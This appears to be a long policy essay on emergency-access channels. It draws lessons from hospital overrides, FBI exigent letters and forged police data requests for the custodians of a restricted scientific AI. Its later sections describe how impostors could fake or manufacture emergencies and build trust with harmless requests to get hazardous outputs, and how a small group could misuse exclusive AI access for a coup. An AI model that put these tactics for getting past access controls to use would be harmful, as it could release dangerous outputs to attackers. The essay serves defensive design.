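Once the warning was in place, staff outside the authorised group tried to open genetic reports 5,608 times. They went ahead 3,071 times and gave up 2,537 times (45%). Ferreira and colleagues count the abandoned attempts as unauthorised accesses that the system prevented. If this is right, a warning and a request for a reason stopped nearly half the attempts without denying anyone access, which would be a very good result for such a simple measure.

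Users who withdrew may not have had second thoughts. In 93% of the withdrawals, the user closed the window, and Ferreira and colleagues suspect that some were restarting the program to try again. The behavior of the heaviest users fits this suspicion. In 2009 and 2010, one of them went ahead 67 times and gave up 67 times, which looks more like closing a warning and returning than reconsidering.

The before-and-after numbers are also discouraging. People outside the group accounted for 842 of the 1,001 openings (84%) before the warning and 3,071 of 3,638 (also 84%) after it.

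There is little sign that the warning reduced how often outsiders read genetic reports. The number they opened rose from about 47 a month to about 70, while the number available rose from 2,875 to 7,774, so the monthly rate per report fell by about 45%. But the rate for authorised staff, who never saw the warning, fell by about 46%, so something else probably caused both falls. For example, many of the added reports may have been old ones that nobody needed. The comparison is rough, because authorised staff opened only 159 reports in the first period and the membership of that group may have changed.

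Their reasons help to explain why they persisted. For the 3,071 overrides, they chose as follows:

| Reason given | Overrides | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent need to see the report | 1,229 | 40% |
| Belongs, or should belong, to the authorised group | 834 | 27% |
| A reason the user typed in | 1,008 | 33% |

In 525 of the typed reasons, staff wrote that they were the patient's doctor and had ordered the test. If this was true, the rule was stopping doctors from reading results they had asked for. These doctors had a good reason to open the report, even if there was no emergency. The hospital could avoid such overrides by letting whoever orders a test read the result.

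The table also gives a rough estimate of *q*, the share of real emergencies. In Porto it was 40% if every claim of urgency was true and no other override was urgent. With the invented harm figures used earlier, the tolerable chance of misuse would then be 0.4% per use instead of 1%.

Some of the claims were probably false. The three heaviest users each repeated a single reason almost every time for four years. One claimed urgency 134 times, another always claimed to belong to the group, and the third typed 124 times that they had requested the test. The first user may have had 134 urgent cases, but the log would look the same if they had picked the option that dismissed the warning fastest. The system also accepted six blank reasons. But some people who chose another reason may also have been in a hurry, so the true share of urgent cases could be higher than 40%.

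### Australia: most overrides overrode nothing

My Health Record is Australia's national system that holds an online summary of each patient's health information. By 2019, nine in ten Australians had a record. Patients can restrict their record with an access code, and health-care providers can override the code with the emergency access function.

The Australian rule defines what counts as an emergency, unlike Porto's invitation to claim an "urgency". Section 64 of the My Health Records Act 2012 lets providers override the controls if they reasonably believe that this is necessary to lessen or prevent a serious threat to someone's life, health or safety, and that getting the patient's consent is unreasonable or impracticable. They may also override the controls if they reasonably believe this is necessary to lessen or prevent a serious threat to public health or safety, and in that case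 they need not seek consent.

The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) gives examples of how the test applies. Hospital staff may use the function to treat an unconscious patient after a car crash. They may also use it to search the records of recent arrivals for the source of a dangerous infection, which is close to what a health agency might want from a scientific AI. They may not use it just because they work in an emergency department or because a patient has forgotten the code, since the patient can reset it.

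The procedure is quick. The provider clicks on the function and, when prompted, confirms that the legal conditions are met. The system notifies the Australian Digital Health Agency, which runs My Health Record, and patients can choose to get an e-mail or text message as well. The organisation must record what happened and why it could not get consent. OAIC recommends consulting a colleague first where possible, but no second person has to agree.

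The whole organisation then has access for five days and can request it again if the emergency continues. Access ends automatically, so nobody has to remember to close the record. But five days is a long time if the patient wakes up after an hour and could be asked for the code, and colleagues who never saw the confirmation message could presumably read the record in the meantime. *An Extended Consent-Based Access Control Framework* describes a narrower design, in which the software issues a signed token that sets which records may be released and how long the permission lasts.

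The Australian National Audit Office examined the emergency access function in 2019. Monthly uses had risen from 80 in July 2018 to 205 in March 2019, while the system expanded from people who had signed up to everyone who had not opted out. Emergency uses were still only about 0.1% of all accesses to the system, a far smaller share than in Norway.

Only 8.2% of the uses involved a record with advanced access controls, the settings the function is meant to override. In the rest, the provider could have opened the record in the usual way. Very few patients had restricted their records. In June 2019, 27,215 records had an access code, about 0.1% of the total.

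ANAO describes the 8.2% as the uses in which staff used the function as intended. The figure does not measure how many uses were lawful or responded to a real emergency. A doctor who used the function for an unconscious patient whose record had no access code may have met every condition in section 64 but would still fall in the 91.8%, while a pharmacist who opened a restricted record out of curiosity would fall in the 8.2%. Most of the overrides were unnecessary, but overriding an open record shows the provider nothing they could not already see.

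The figure suggests that some people were responding to a block. If providers had clicked at random, about one use in 1,000 would have involved a record with a code. The actual share was about 80 times higher. Patients with codes may see doctors more often, but this is unlikely to explain so large a difference.

The auditors were more critical of the follow-up. The Digital Health Agency asked for a written explanation of every use, which none of the Norwegian trusts did. Some providers never replied, and some replies pointed to a possible breach of the law. By the time of the audit, neither the agency nor the providers had reported any of these cases to the Information Commissioner. The agency had collected the evidence needed for a review but had no documented procedure for using it.

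### What the clinics thought they were doing

Providers used the function 6,557 times in 2022, or about 546 times a month, more than two and a half times the rate in March 2019. Use of the whole system may also have grown, so the increase doesn't prove that providers had become more willing to override.

OAIC's *My Health Record Emergency Access*, published in June 2024, reports a survey of 150 general practice clinics and 150 pharmacies that had used emergency access at least once in 2022. Of these, 272 answered at least part of the survey. OAIC chose the organisations from the Digital Health Agency's logs and deliberately included some with a high potential privacy risk, so the results may be worse than a random sample would have given. OAIC could not assess public hospitals under the power it used for this survey.

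Of the 222 organisations that answered a question about how often they had used the emergency access function, 145 said they had not used it at all, though all 145 had. Only 37 gave the right number. Under 13% reviewed their access logs, and 28% said they recorded each use. Written rules did not help much, since almost half of the 89 organisations whose policies covered keeping records of emergency access did not keep them.

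Two of the findings on reasons seem to contradict each other. Over 63% of respondents chose no reason that fits section 64, which suggests widespread abuse, yet only 5% gave nothing but unlawful reasons. They fit together because the Act allows some uses outside an emergency, and because many respondents could not give a reason. The groups below follow from OAIC's counts, with the first two worked out by subtraction:

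| Reasons the organisation gave for its use | Organisations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| At least one that fits section 64 | about 100 | 37% |
| None that fits section 64, but at least one that the Act otherwise allows | about 60 | 22% |
| Only reasons the Act does not allow | 14 | 5% |
| Unsure of the reason, or unaware of any use | 98 | 36% |

The 63% covers the last three rows, and the 5% covers only the third. The most common reason in the second row was that the patient had consented. A provider who has consent may lawfully read the record, but should ask the patient for their code to do so. Some respondents had also used the emergency function to look at their own records.

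The survey gives little evidence of bad faith, although organisations were reporting on themselves and had an incentive to choose a lawful reason. It gives much stronger evidence that managers didn't know what their staff were doing. More than a third of the organisations could not say why anyone had used the function, so the 5% could easily be too low. Sixteen organisations had noticed possible or actual misuse, and fewer than half of them made the legally required report to the authorities.

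### What carries over to a scientific AI

A restricted scientific AI might have a few dozen users and go years between crises, so its custodians would not have too much to review, as the Norwegian reviewers did. If a health agency asked 200 questions during an outbreak and a virologist spent ten minutes on each, reviewing the whole log would take about 33 hours, so custodians should check all of it rather than a sample.

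They could also require more detailed reasons. A doctor with a collapsing patient has no time to write a paragraph, but a scientist who expects to work on an answer for days can spend two minutes explaining what it is for. The explanation would still be unverified. At Porto, users with urgent cases and users who were impatient could choose the same option, and an impostor could write a convincing paragraph.

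Overrides became routine in hospitals less because of emergencies than because ordinary rules did not fit people's work, and the same could easily happen with a restricted scientific AI. A researcher who had a grant deadline but had to wait ten working days for normal approval would be tempted to call a question urgent, much as Porto's doctors overrode a rule that hid their own patients' test results. Faster normal approval, for example by an on-call board, would remove much of the temptation. When someone uses the emergency channel for routine work, custodians should ask what was wrong with the normal route as well as whether to punish the user.

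When emergency access is used so rarely, a gradual drift away from its original purpose might be hard to see. Suppose the health agency gets emergency access to ask about one virus, renews it every five days, and by the fourth month is asking about unrelated viruses. The custodians' records would show a single emergency. To notice the change, the custodians would have to count the questions and compare each with the emergency the agency originally described. Oslo and Trondheim had no emergency accesses to count, because their staff had a broader exception under another name.

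Needless overrides would be more dangerous with the AI than they were in Australia, where most overrides revealed nothing new because the records were already open. If an agency used the AI's emergency channel to get a forecast of hospital beds, and this opened everything, its staff would also gain access to hazardous outputs they did not need. An override should therefore open only the part of the AI needed for the emergency.

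Staff would understand emergency access even less if they rarely used it. Norwegian staff misunderstood the access types in systems they worked with every day, and fewer than half of the Australian respondents trained their staff in emergency access. A scientist at a health agency might use the AI's emergency channel once in a career, at night, with people dying. The custodians should also not rely on the agency's own account of what its staff did. The Australian clinics' accounts were often wrong, and OAIC could tell only because the Digital Health Agency kept a separate central log.

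Patients also help hospitals detect misuse. In Trondheim, patients' tips helped expose snooping, and Australians can ask for a text message whenever someone uses emergency access on their record. A hazardous answer from a scientific AI isn't about a particular person, and the people it could hurt wouldn't know it existed. None of them would complain or ask to see the log, so the custodians would have to assign someone to review it.

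## How do insiders and impostors abuse emergency channels?

Most of the hospital staff who overrode access limits without an emergency seem to have been impatient or confused. Other people abuse emergency channels knowingly. Insiders, who are entitled to use a channel, claim emergencies that do not exist or use a real emergency to get something unrelated. Impostors pretend to be insiders. The best evidence comes from telephone and internet companies, whose position is much like that of an AI's custodians. These companies normally release customer records only on a formal legal demand but can release them without one in an emergency.

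### False claims of urgency

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, a telephone company stationed one of its fraud analysts in the FBI's New York office to help trace the hijackers' calls. At first the FBI gave the analyst grand jury subpoenas for the records it wanted. Later it gave the analyst "exigent letters", which asked for the records at once and promised that a subpoena would follow.

Fine (2010), in *Statement of Glenn A. Fine, Inspector General, U.S. Department of Justice*, told Congress that several of the New York employees brought the practice of using exigent letters to FBI headquarters in 2003, when they moved there to help set up its Communications Analysis Unit. Three telephone companies placed employees in the unit's office, where they could search their companies' databases on request. Between March 2003 and November 2006, the unit issued at least 722 exigent letters,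 covering more than 2,000 telephone numbers.

Most of the letters claimed both that there were "exigent circumstances" and that prosecutors already had the request for a subpoena. Fine found that there was no emergency behind many of the letters, and that in most cases nobody had sought a subpoena. Fine gave no figure for the letters that lacked an emergency, and one would be hard to produce because staff had not recorded why they needed the records. The inspector general's first report, in March 2007, had counted 739 letters and about 3,000 numbers across the larger section to which the unit belonged. According to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Use of Exigent Letters* (2010), that first report found only that staff "sometimes" used the letters without an emergency. The finding that many letters lacked one came from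 a later, closer investigation.

Federal law already let telephone companies hand over records voluntarily in certain emergencies, but many of the FBI's exigent letters did not meet the law's conditions. FBI staff improvised a looser exception even though a lawful one existed, which weakens the argument that custodians can prevent improvised exceptions by writing a proper one. But the staff also knew little about the lawful routes. Investigators interviewed 29 of the unit's employees, and 27 had little or no experience with national security letters, the FBI's usual legal demand for such records. None of the supervisory agents interviewed had received training on the rules before March 2007.

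Investigators asked staff why they had signed letters they knew were untrue. Some thought someone else had approved the letters. Others had inherited the practice and felt unable to change it. Still others pointed out that the telephone companies accepted the letters, or considered the follow-up someone else's job. None described a plan to deceive anyone, but together their reasons for signing kept the practice going for more than three years.

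The telephone companies could have stopped the abuse by asking for the subpoenas the FBI had promised. But FBI staff came to see the companies' employees as part of the team, and the employees sometimes drafted the letters for the FBI to sign. A senior counterterrorism official said it was "like having the ATM in your living room". FBI staff also made requests for at least 3,500 numbers by e-mail, in conversation and on sticky notes.

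With an exigent letter, as with break-glass access, the FBI got the records first and was supposed to justify the request afterwards, but it often never did. FBI lawyers learned of the letters in late 2004 and did not stop them. In 2006 the FBI issued 11 "blanket" national security letters to cover its earlier requests, although the law did not allow retroactive demands. It did not disclose in any of the 11 that it already had the records, in some cases for more than three years. Joseph Billy, the assistant director for counterterrorism, told the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General that "there was never a timeout period to any of this" in which someone checked compliance.

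After outsiders exposed the practice in the March 2007 report, the FBI abolished exigent letters and replaced them largely with lawful routes that already existed. It told staff how to make proper emergency requests, trained them, and moved the telephone companies' employees out of its offices. It later purged the records for nearly 20% of the numbers listed in the exigent and blanket letters.

Fine also acknowledged that the FBI had used some of the improperly obtained records to assess some of the most serious terrorist threats of those years. Such a channel is hard to close because its defenders can point to a case in which it helped.

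In the invented outbreak, the health agency that contacts the custodians on Thursday evening is telling the truth. A false claim is more likely to come months later, when a colleague working on an ordinary flu season copies the wording of that first request and promises to send the justification on Monday. By then the custodians' duty officer may know the agency's staff well, and the custodians might even have stationed someone at the agency to speed up requests, as the telephone companies did. Fine concluded that shared offices and poor supervision contributed to the abuses. The custodians should stay separate from the agency and refuse a new request from anyone who still owes them a justification for the last one.

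### Impersonation

American police normally need a warrant or subpoena to find out who is behind an online account. When a life is in danger, they can instead send an emergency data request, which describes the danger and needs no judge's approval. Criminals have learned to send these requests from hacked police e-mail accounts.

Krebs on Security (2022) reported a fraudulent emergency request sent to Discord, a messaging platform, early that year. The sender asked for the internet addresses used by accounts tied to the phone number of an 18-year-old in Indiana, and Discord supplied them. The request came from a genuine police account, and Discord said it had checked this, but it learned only later that someone else was using the account.

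Apple and Meta had made the same mistake in mid-2021, releasing customers' home addresses, phone numbers and internet addresses, according to Claims Journal's *Apple and Meta Gave User Data to Hackers Who Used Forged Legal* (2022), a reprint of a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources. One source said the criminals used the information to harass people, and three said its main use may have been fraud.

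Forging requests took little skill. A 14-year-old in Britain advertised forged requests in April 2021 for $100 to $250 each, and a security executive told Bloomberg that stolen police e-mail accounts cost $10 to $50. By 2024 another seller was charging $1,000 to $3,000 for each successful request, according to Krebs on Security (2024). The higher price may mean that companies had become harder to fool, but two advertisements are weak evidence of a trend.

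The FBI's *Easy Access to Information for Conducting Fraudulent Emergency Data Requests* (2024), a November notice to companies, warned that such fraud was increasing. According to the notice, in March 2024 a criminal posted photos on an online forum of a forged request to PayPal about a supposed child-trafficking investigation. PayPal refused the request, even though it included a case number and a legal code. The FBI advised companies to look for doctored signatures and for cited laws that did not match the country of origin, and to contact the sending authority if they were suspicious.

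Forgers have adapted to such checks. Jacobs's *Hackers are pretending to be cops* describes a group that obtained a customer's details from Charter Communications, an American internet provider. The group used the names of real officers and a web domain that closely resembled a Florida sheriff's. When it sent another request to Amazon, staff phoned to confirm it, noticed irregularities and blocked the impostor.

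In the most recent case, which involved more sensitive data, the British financial company Revolut admitted in September 2026 that it had released customer information to someone using a real government agency's e-mail domain. Notices to customers listed passport copies, bank statements and transaction histories, according to *Revolut handed customer data to fraudsters using government email account* (Martin, 2026). Martin describes the messages as emergency data requests, while Revolut's statement mentions only "fraudulent requests for information". A source close to the company said about 680 people were affected, according to *Revolut Faces Extortion Threats Following Email Scam* (PYMNTS, 2026). Many of the apparent targets were wealthy people in the cryptocurrency business, and some now fear that criminals will use violence to take their money.

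Nobody knows what share of emergency requests are forged, because a successful forgery looks like a genuine request. Companies grant most emergency requests. Apple supplied data for 93% of the 1,162 it received in the second half of 2020, and Meta supplied at least some data for 77% of the 21,700 it received in the first half of 2021. Kodex, a firm that screens police requests for technology companies, told Krebs on Security that 485 of the 1,597 emergency requests it handled in a year (30%) had failed a second check. A failed check does not prove fraud, and Kodex has an interest in making the problem look large. But if a tenth of those failures were forgeries, about 3% of the requests Kodex handled would have been fraudulent.

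### Why urgency defeats verification

A company that answers an emergency request immediately may help a criminal, but someone may die if it stops to check the request first. Allison Nixon, a security researcher who studied forged requests, said that behind every mistake was "a person trying to do the right thing". Impostors depend on that person's conscience, and they have reason to invent a terrible emergency because it makes delay feel worse.

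It is also difficult to check whether a request comes from a real officer. The United States alone has about 18,000 police agencies, and Mark Rasch, a former federal prosecutor, told Krebs on Security that there is no validated list of the officers who may make these requests. Nicholas Weaver, a security specialist at Berkeley, suggested that the FBI could vouch for every local force, but doubted that even the FBI could verify a small department in real time. The previous November, hackers had abused an FBI system to send thousands of fake alerts from a real FBI address. Weaver called the problem "fundamentally unfixable" without a new approach to identity on the internet.

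Custodians of a scientific AI would have an easier task. They could also wait longer, and they would deal with perhaps a few hundred health agencies, whose telephone numbers they could collect in advance.

Take the invented figures used earlier, in which a real emergency use averts 1,000 units of harm and a misuse costs 100,000. Suppose that calling the agency back takes an hour, which costs a genuine agency 1% of the benefit, or 10 units, and that the call exposes nine impostors in ten. If *p* is the share of callers who are impostors, the call is worth making when

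0.9 × 100,000 × *p* > 10 × (1 − *p*)

This holds whenever more than about one caller in 9,000 is an impostor.

Suppose police are trying to find a suicidal person. An hour's delay might lose half the benefit, or 500 units, while giving a stranger's address to an impostor might do 1,000 units of harm. The same call is then worth making only if more than about 36% of callers are impostors. A company that answers the police within minutes may therefore be acting sensibly, even though it will sometimes be fooled. Custodians would be unwise to copy it, because in their case a delay does much less harm and a mistake does far more.

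An impostor who understood this would try to make the outbreak resemble the suicide case by insisting that they needed one particular answer within minutes. Custodians should be suspicious of this claim, because a laboratory will take days or weeks to act on most answers about a vaccine.

Telephoning the agency would not expose an impostor who worked there or had hijacked its phones as well as its e-mail. An impostor might also build trust by making harmless requests first. Matt Donahue, who founded Kodex, described to Krebs on Security a hypothetical fraudster who first asks a company only to freeze an account. The company is giving nothing away, so it agrees, and it trusts the same sender more when a request for the money arrives weeks later. Similarly, someone posing as a health agency could spend a week asking the AI for hospital-bed forecasts, then put a hazardous question to a duty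 officer who had come to trust the sender. Custodians should probably open the harmless part of the AI immediately, but they must not treat good behaviour there as proof of identity.

### Manufactured emergencies

An attacker can create evidence of an emergency instead of lying about one. For example, a building may unlock its doors when the fire alarm sounds so that people can get out, and a burglar who sets off the alarm can then enter without a key.

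In *Addressing Security and Privacy Challenges in Internet of Things*, Mosenia (2017) studied systems that respond automatically to sensors, where an attacker can exploit weaknesses in a safety mechanism to trigger its emergency response when nothing is wrong. Mosenia demonstrated that such attacks were possible against home and industrial monitoring systems, and lists overriding access controls among the possible consequences. These were research demonstrations, so they don't show how often criminals use the attack.

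Criminals also fabricate emergencies for other purposes. The Recursion Team, a hacking group that investigators linked to some of the forged data requests, also took part in "swatting", according to Krebs on Security. Swatting means reporting an invented bomb threat or hostage situation so that armed police, who believe the report, go to a victim's home.

A manufactured outbreak would be harder for custodians to detect than an impostor, because the agency requesting access would be genuine and its staff would believe the outbreak was real. If the custodians called back, the staff would confirm everything. The attacker might have planted false laboratory results or invented reports from several clinics. The lack of real patients would expose the deception within days, but the emergency channel is meant to open within hours. An attacker could even release a real pathogen to get the AI opened,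 in which case checking the facts would reveal nothing false.

Nobody has documented an attempt of this kind against a scientific AI. An attacker who raised a false alarm would also need an accomplice at the health agency, or access to its computers, because the AI would give answers only to the agency, whereas opening a building's doors lets in anyone standing outside. Custodians can keep this obstacle in place by opening the AI to one named agency at a time. If they instead relaxed the rules for every laboratory that said it was working on the outbreak, an attacker could raise a false alarm, say the same, and get access directly.

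### Widening the scope of a real emergency

The FBI's New York office made arrangements during a real emergency in September 2001 that later served other purposes. In one, called a "sneak peek", a telephone company's employee looked up a number and told the FBI what records existed, or let an agent read the screen. Fine found that staff used sneak peeks routinely, including to investigate press leaks and look for fugitives. Those cases did not meet the conditions of the legal exception for emergencies.

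In three leak investigations, the FBI sought reporters' telephone records without the Attorney General's required approval, and in two of them it received records or other information about calls. It obtained one set of reporters' records through an exigent letter and loaded them into a database, where they stayed for more than three years, until the inspector general's investigators established that the FBI should not have had them.

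The requests were also too broad, even when the investigation was proper. Many did not specify a range of dates, so the companies handed over records covering longer periods than the usual legal process would have allowed, including records unrelated to the case. The FBI put many of these records into databases that authorised employees across the government could search, even if they had no part in the emergency.

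A health agency could widen its access to the AI in three ways. Its staff might use an outbreak to ask about a pathogen that interests the defence ministry. They might ask a question so general that the answer covers a whole family of viruses when they need to know about only one. Or they might ask a proper question and pass the answer to another ministry that the custodians would have turned away. The last is the hardest for custodians to deal with, because their log would show a genuine agency asking a relevant question in a real emergency.

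Custodians can do something about the first two. A request for telephone records should give a range of dates, and a request to the AI could similarly name the virus and the decision the answer will inform, so that a reviewer could compare each question with the stated purpose. To limit onward sharing, custodians would have to rely mainly on conditions agreed beforehand, such as a list of people who may see the answers, and on the agency's wish to be helped again.

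### Custodians who declare their own emergency

The custodians are insiders too. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could allow a very small group to seize power. One route they describe is exclusive access, in which only a few senior people in an AI project or a government can use superhuman abilities in areas such as weapons development, strategy, persuasion and cyberattack. A crisis could give such a group an excuse to exclude everyone else. In the outbreak, two of the seven custodians might declare there was no time to consult the others, open the AI on the agency's behalf, and ask it questions for their own purposes.

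The danger that a small group would use an emergency channel to help stage a coup is conjectural. The restriction on the AI creates exclusive access with or without such a channel, and custodians who wanted to misuse the AI could conspire to approve one another's requests when there was no emergency. A channel that admits outside agencies and records every use might make it harder for a small group to keep the AI to itself. An AI that only answers questions also cannot carry out a coup, so the group would still need people willing to act on its advice.

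The reply is strongest when an emergency does not reduce the number of custodians who must agree. If normal approval takes four of the seven and emergency access takes one, a single dishonest custodian can use the emergency channel to get access that would otherwise require three accomplices. The point about needing willing helpers is weaker, because a plan for a cyberattack or a weapon could make a small group much more dangerous even if it recruited no one else.

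Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend sharing the most capable AI systems among several parties, so that no small group has them to itself. Sharing a restricted scientific AI conflicts with the reason for restricting it, because each additional user could leak a hazardous output. Custodians could share oversight more safely than answers. An outside body could learn immediately who had opened the AI and on what grounds, without seeing its answers.

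## Who should decide that there is an emergency?

The two dishonest custodians in the last example declared an emergency and then used the AI themselves. An emergency channel's rules can instead require the declarer, the user and the reviewer to be different people. The declarer decides whether the trigger, the condition that must be true before anyone may use the channel, has been met. If it has, the user questions the AI. The reviewer then examines what the user did and can impose consequences.

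A hospital doctor who overrides a patient's access settings both declares the emergency and uses the access, and someone else is supposed to review the override. When the FBI used exigent letters to get phone records, it declared the emergencies, obtained the records and reviewed its own requests for several years.

### Separating the declarer from the user

In the Roman Republic, the dictatorship was the most dangerous office, and the person who declared the emergency was kept separate from the person who used the emergency powers. In ordinary times two consuls shared command, and each could block the other. In a crisis one of them, usually at the Senate's request, named a dictator, who outranked both consuls and held power for no more than six months. Because the consul lost authority by naming a dictator, he had a reason to make sure the danger was real.

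This protection worked only while the people appointing the dictator could safely refuse. In 82 BC Sulla, whose army had just taken Rome, obtained a dictatorship with no time limit, and in 44 BC Julius Caesar became dictator for life.

Custodians can give themselves a similar incentive by barring anyone who votes to open the AI from seeing its answers. But requiring someone other than the user to declare the emergency can cause delay, because that person has to be awake, reachable and able to understand the request. Having someone else review the user's actions afterwards causes no such delay, so custodians have little reason ever to let users review themselves. They might still let a user declare the emergency when a delay would do more harm than a mistake.

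They also need a trigger. They could wait for an outside event, accept the user's reasonable belief, or hold a vote.

### Waiting for the World Health Organization

For a health agency, the obvious outside event is a public health emergency of international concern. The Director-General of the World Health Organization (WHO) declares one under the International Health Regulations, normally after hearing from a committee of experts. According to Global Times' *DR Congo Ebola outbreak not considered health emergency of int'l concern*, the event must be serious, sudden, unusual or unexpected, must have implications beyond the affected country, and may require immediate international action.

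An impostor with a stolen e-mail account cannot fake such a declaration, and neither the agency nor the custodians control it, but it can come very late.

| Outbreak | First official report | WHO declaration | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ebola, West Africa | 23 March 2014 | 8 August 2014 | 138 |
| Ebola, eastern Congo | 1 August 2018 | 17 July 2019 | 350 |
| COVID-19 | 31 December 2019 | 30 January 2020 | 30 |
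| Ebola, Congo and Uganda | 15 May 2026 | 17 May 2026 | 2 |

These figures understate the delay, because a virus spreads before anyone reports it. In West Africa, the first known patient fell ill about three months before the first official report.

During the 350 days in eastern Congo, the committee repeatedly considered whether to declare an international emergency. Global Times reported that in June 2019 it declined for the third time, although Uganda had confirmed cases that week. The committee accepted that Congo and the region faced an emergency but did not think the outbreak met all the criteria for an international one.

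In 2026 the Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, consulted the health ministers of Congo and Uganda and declared the emergency before convening the committee. He was the first Director-General to act in that order, according to WHO (2026). The committee's recommendations followed on 22 May, in WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026). Letting one person declare an emergency before hearing from the experts saved days, and perhaps much longer.

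It did not contain the outbreak. Six months later the virus had infected more than 11,300 people and killed 5,500, according to WHO figures in Axadle's *DRC’s Ebola crisis deepens as WHO maintains its response*, which also describes attacks on health workers and supply shortages. dpa-AFX's *WHO Updates Guidelines To Control Ebola Outbreak In DR Congo* (2026) reported that in late November WHO was still urging faster research and trials of possible vaccines and treatments. A scientific AI might therefore have been useful for months after the first night.

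A WHO declaration can also be too broad a trigger. Polio has been an international emergency since May 2014, so a channel that opened during any such emergency would have stayed open for more than a decade. Custodians would have to tie access to the disease named in the declaration, and even then the declaration would not show that the agency needed this AI.

Countries added a higher level of emergency, the "pandemic emergency", to the International Health Regulations in amendments adopted on 1 June 2024, according to the German Federal Ministry of Health's *Amendments to the International Health Regulations (IHR)*. The amendments took effect on 19 September 2025, as WHO's *Amended International Health Regulations enter into force* (2025) announced. A pandemic emergency is an international emergency caused by a communicable disease that has spread widely across several countries, is overwhelming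 their health systems and is causing substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so. It must also require a faster and better coordinated international response.

This level would rule out many lesser emergencies, but it could leave custodians waiting while an outbreak grew. WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) records that in May the Director-General did not think the Ebola outbreak met the criteria. According to South Centre (2025), an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, the United States and a few other countries have rejected the amendments. American custodians could still write the new level into their own rules, since they don't need their government's consent to treat a public announcement as a trigger.

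### Accepting the user's belief

Under a reasonable-belief test, such as the one in section 64 of Australia's My Health Records Act, the user decides whether there is an emergency. The user must actually believe there is one, on grounds that a sensible person in the same position would accept. A user who turns out to be wrong has not necessarily broken the rule.

A user's reasonable belief that there is an emergency is the quickest trigger, and it works well when the user is the person closest to the facts. A virologist who has just seen the first samples may know more than anyone the custodians could consult. But users judge their own need, and people who want access tend to find their own reasons persuasive. The test also gives no protection against a faked outbreak, because staff fooled by planted laboratory results have reasonable grounds for their belief.

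The reviewer has to judge the user's belief that there was an emergency by what the user knew at the time. If the user recorded nothing before opening the AI, the reviewer will probably get an account that was written after everyone knew how the outbreak developed and that makes the user's reasons look better than they were. Custodians who adopt this test should therefore collect the user's reasons before the user asks the AI anything, even if nobody checks them right away.

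### Requiring a vote

Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act, which dates from 1932, lets America's central bank lend to businesses other than banks in an emergency. According to Federal Reserve History's *Emergency Lending to Nonbank Borrowers*, the circumstances must be "unusual and exigent", and at least five members of the Federal Reserve Board must vote for the loan. Borrowers must also offer acceptable collateral and show that they cannot get enough credit elsewhere. The Board has seven seats, so the vote is a kind of k-of-n approval, which requires any k of n named people to agree.

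The Fed's emergency lending power went unused for more than seven decades before the financial crisis of 2008, according to Sastry (2018). The Fed then used it to support JPMorgan's purchase of the investment bank Bear Stearns, to rescue the insurer AIG, and to lend more widely to troubled markets. Hospital staff, by contrast, came to use their overrides routinely. The voting rule may have helped keep emergency lending rare, but financial crises also happen much less often than doctors need a record.

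The Fed's use of its emergency lending power is widely regarded as extremely successful in keeping the financial system stable, according to Business Law Today's *Revised Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act*. Congress still narrowed the power in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. The Fed may now use it only for programmes open to a broad group of borrowers, and may not use it to lend to insolvent borrowers or rescue a single company.

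The Congressional Research Service notes that Dodd-Frank kept both the "unusual and exigent" wording and the requirement for five votes. But Congress limited what the Fed could do in an emergency and gave people outside the Fed a role. The Federal Reserve's *Emergency Credit* explains that the Treasury Secretary must approve each programme. The Fed must also report its actions to congressional committees, the Government Accountability Office audits the programmes, and the public eventually sees the records.

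The need for Treasury approval does not seem to have caused much delay in 2020. On 17 March, six days after WHO first called COVID-19 a pandemic, the Fed announced emergency support for the market in short-term business loans, with the Treasury's approval. But this was an easy case because both wanted to act. Politicians still disagree about whether the limits are right. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Reserve* (2020), Jerome Powell, then the Fed's chairman, opposed tightening them because the Fed must be able to respond "flexibly and nimbly". Jeb Hensarling, a former chairman of the House Financial Services Committee, argued that Dodd-Frank had "tried but failed" to restrain emergency lending.

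The Fed also has a rule for absent voters. If only two to four members are available, they can approve the loan unanimously. Custodians need a similar rule because a disaster might cut most of them off, but the two dishonest custodians could abuse it by claiming that they couldn't reach the others. Someone other than the custodians who want to proceed should therefore confirm that the rest are unreachable.

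### Declaring too late and declaring falsely

Whoever declares an emergency may do so too late, which leaves a real agency without help, or falsely, which exposes hazardous outputs for no benefit. Waiting for WHO to declare one makes false declarations unlikely but late ones more likely, while accepting the user's belief that there is an emergency has the opposite effect. A vote falls somewhere between the two, depending on how many votes are required.

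Take the invented figures used earlier, in which a real emergency use averts 1,000 units of harm and a misuse costs 100,000. If each opening carries a 0.5% chance of misuse, it costs 500 units on average. Suppose that a second laboratory could settle within a day whether the outbreak is real, and that a day's delay would cut the benefit to 900. Let *p* be the chance, on Thursday evening, that the outbreak is real. Opening immediately is then worth

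1,000 × *p* − 500

while waiting, and opening only if the laboratory confirms the outbreak, is worth

(900 − 500) × *p* = 400 × *p*

Opening access immediately is better than waiting for the laboratory only if *p*, the probability that the outbreak is real, is above about 83%. A declarer who is 70% sure should wait, even though the outbreak is probably real.

Suppose instead that a forecast of hospital beds averts 100 units of harm, or 90 after a day's delay, and that the risk of misuse adds one unit of harm on average. Opening access immediately is then better whenever *p* is above about 9%. The same evidence can therefore justify opening the forecasting tool while the vaccine questions stay closed, so one declaration should not open both.

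The number of votes matters in a similar way. Suppose each of the seven custodians, judging independently, would recognise a real emergency 80% of the time and fall for a false one 10% of the time.

| Votes required | Chance of opening in a real emergency | Chance of opening in a false one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 7 | over 99.9% | 52% |
| 4 of 7 | 97% | 0.3% |
| 5 of 7 | 85% | 0.02% |
| 7 of 7 | 21% | 1 in 10 million |

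If one custodian's vote is enough to open the channel, it opens for about half of all false alarms, because an impostor needs to fool only one person. Requiring seven votes reduces the channel's usefulness, since it then opens in only about one real emergency in five. Requiring four looks like a good compromise on these figures.

In practice the custodians would not judge independently, because they would all read the same laboratory report and hear from the same frightened official. A forgery that fooled one might fool them all. Requiring more votes protects against one careless or corrupt custodian but does little against bad evidence. To guard against that, the custodians need a source that the agency doesn't control, such as the second laboratory.

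### Can a court check the declaration?

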